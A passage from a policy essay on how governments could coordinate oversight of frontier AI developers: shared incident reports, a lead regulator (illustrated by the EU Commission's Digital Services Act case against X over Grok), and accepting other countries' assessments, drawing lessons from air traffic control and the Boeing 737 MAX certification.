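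Sharing reports has a drawback for regulators too. A developer that expects its report to reach five governments, one of which may sue it, has a reason to write as little as possible. If sharing cut the chance that a report reveals a hazard from 70 to 60 percent, three regulators reading it would catch only 56.2 percent of hazards. Regulators could limit this problem by sharing technical facts quickly and keeping them out of penalty proceedings for a time, or by making the fine for an incomplete report larger than the likely fine for the incident.

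### A lead regulator

Countries can also agree to let one authority act for all of them. Dulac and colleagues attribute much of air traffic control's safety to a similar division of work. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and follow strict procedures when an aircraft passes from one to the next, so everyone knows who is responsible for it at each moment.

The EU has arrangements of this kind, such as the AI Office's supervision of general-purpose models. When the Commission opened its Grok case under the Digital Services Act, it took over from the national authorities on the suspected breaches, according to PPC Land. Ireland, where X has its European base, still takes part. IT-Online reports that the Commission had worked closely with the Irish authority before opening the case. X therefore faces one case under that law instead of one in each of the 27 member states.

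The main drawback is that everyone waits for the lead authority. More than ten months after the Commission opened the case, it had reached no decision. Vergnolle considers the case a test of whether the Commission can enforce the law at all, because few kinds of content are more clearly illegal than images of child abuse. She also notes intense American pressure on the Commission to enforce the law less. A government that wants to stop an investigation can do so more easily if it has to persuade only one regulator. But Ofcom was no faster. In October it was still deciding whether it had grounds for a provisional finding, so the delay may have more to do with legal procedure than with having a lead authority.

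Having a lead regulator under one law does not stop other regulators from acting under different laws. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, partly over the deepfakes, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened its own case the same month. This duplication gives some protection if the Commission is slow to act. But outside the EU, no government has agreed to let another lead on frontier models. Such an agreement would be difficult to reach because the natural lead is usually the developer's home government, which has the best access to the developer but also the strongest reason to protect it.

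### Accepting another country's assessment

A government can also accept another's assessment in place of its own. American and European medicines regulators accept each other's inspections of drug factories, which frees inspectors to visit factories elsewhere. For AI, the closest examples are the American state laws that would accept an equivalent federal standard, which does not exist yet. The AI Act would let testing bodies in a country with a suitable EU agreement assess some high-risk systems. That provision doesn't cover safety evaluations of frontier models, and no government is publicly known to accept another's evaluations in place of its own.

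Developers would benefit most if regulators accepted the same evaluations, because developers could then run an evaluation once and submit it in Brussels, Seoul and Sacramento. They can already reuse much of the work, as OpenAI does with its single framework for California and the EU, but each authority can still find that work inadequate.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how acceptance can fail. European regulators had largely relied on the American certification of the aircraft. The American regulator had left much of the work to Boeing, which had not fully explained what a new piece of flight-control software could do. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The regulators that approved the aircraft had depended on the same incomplete information, like the three regulators reading one developer's report.

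Overlap worked better after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU a day later, and the United States only the day after that. European regulators ran their own flight tests before letting it return, which they could do because they had kept their own engineers and the power to ground an aircraft. The AI Office has similar power over models in the EU, but only a small evaluation unit. If it accepted American evaluations to save work, it would still need enough staff testing models to notice when an evaluation was wrong.
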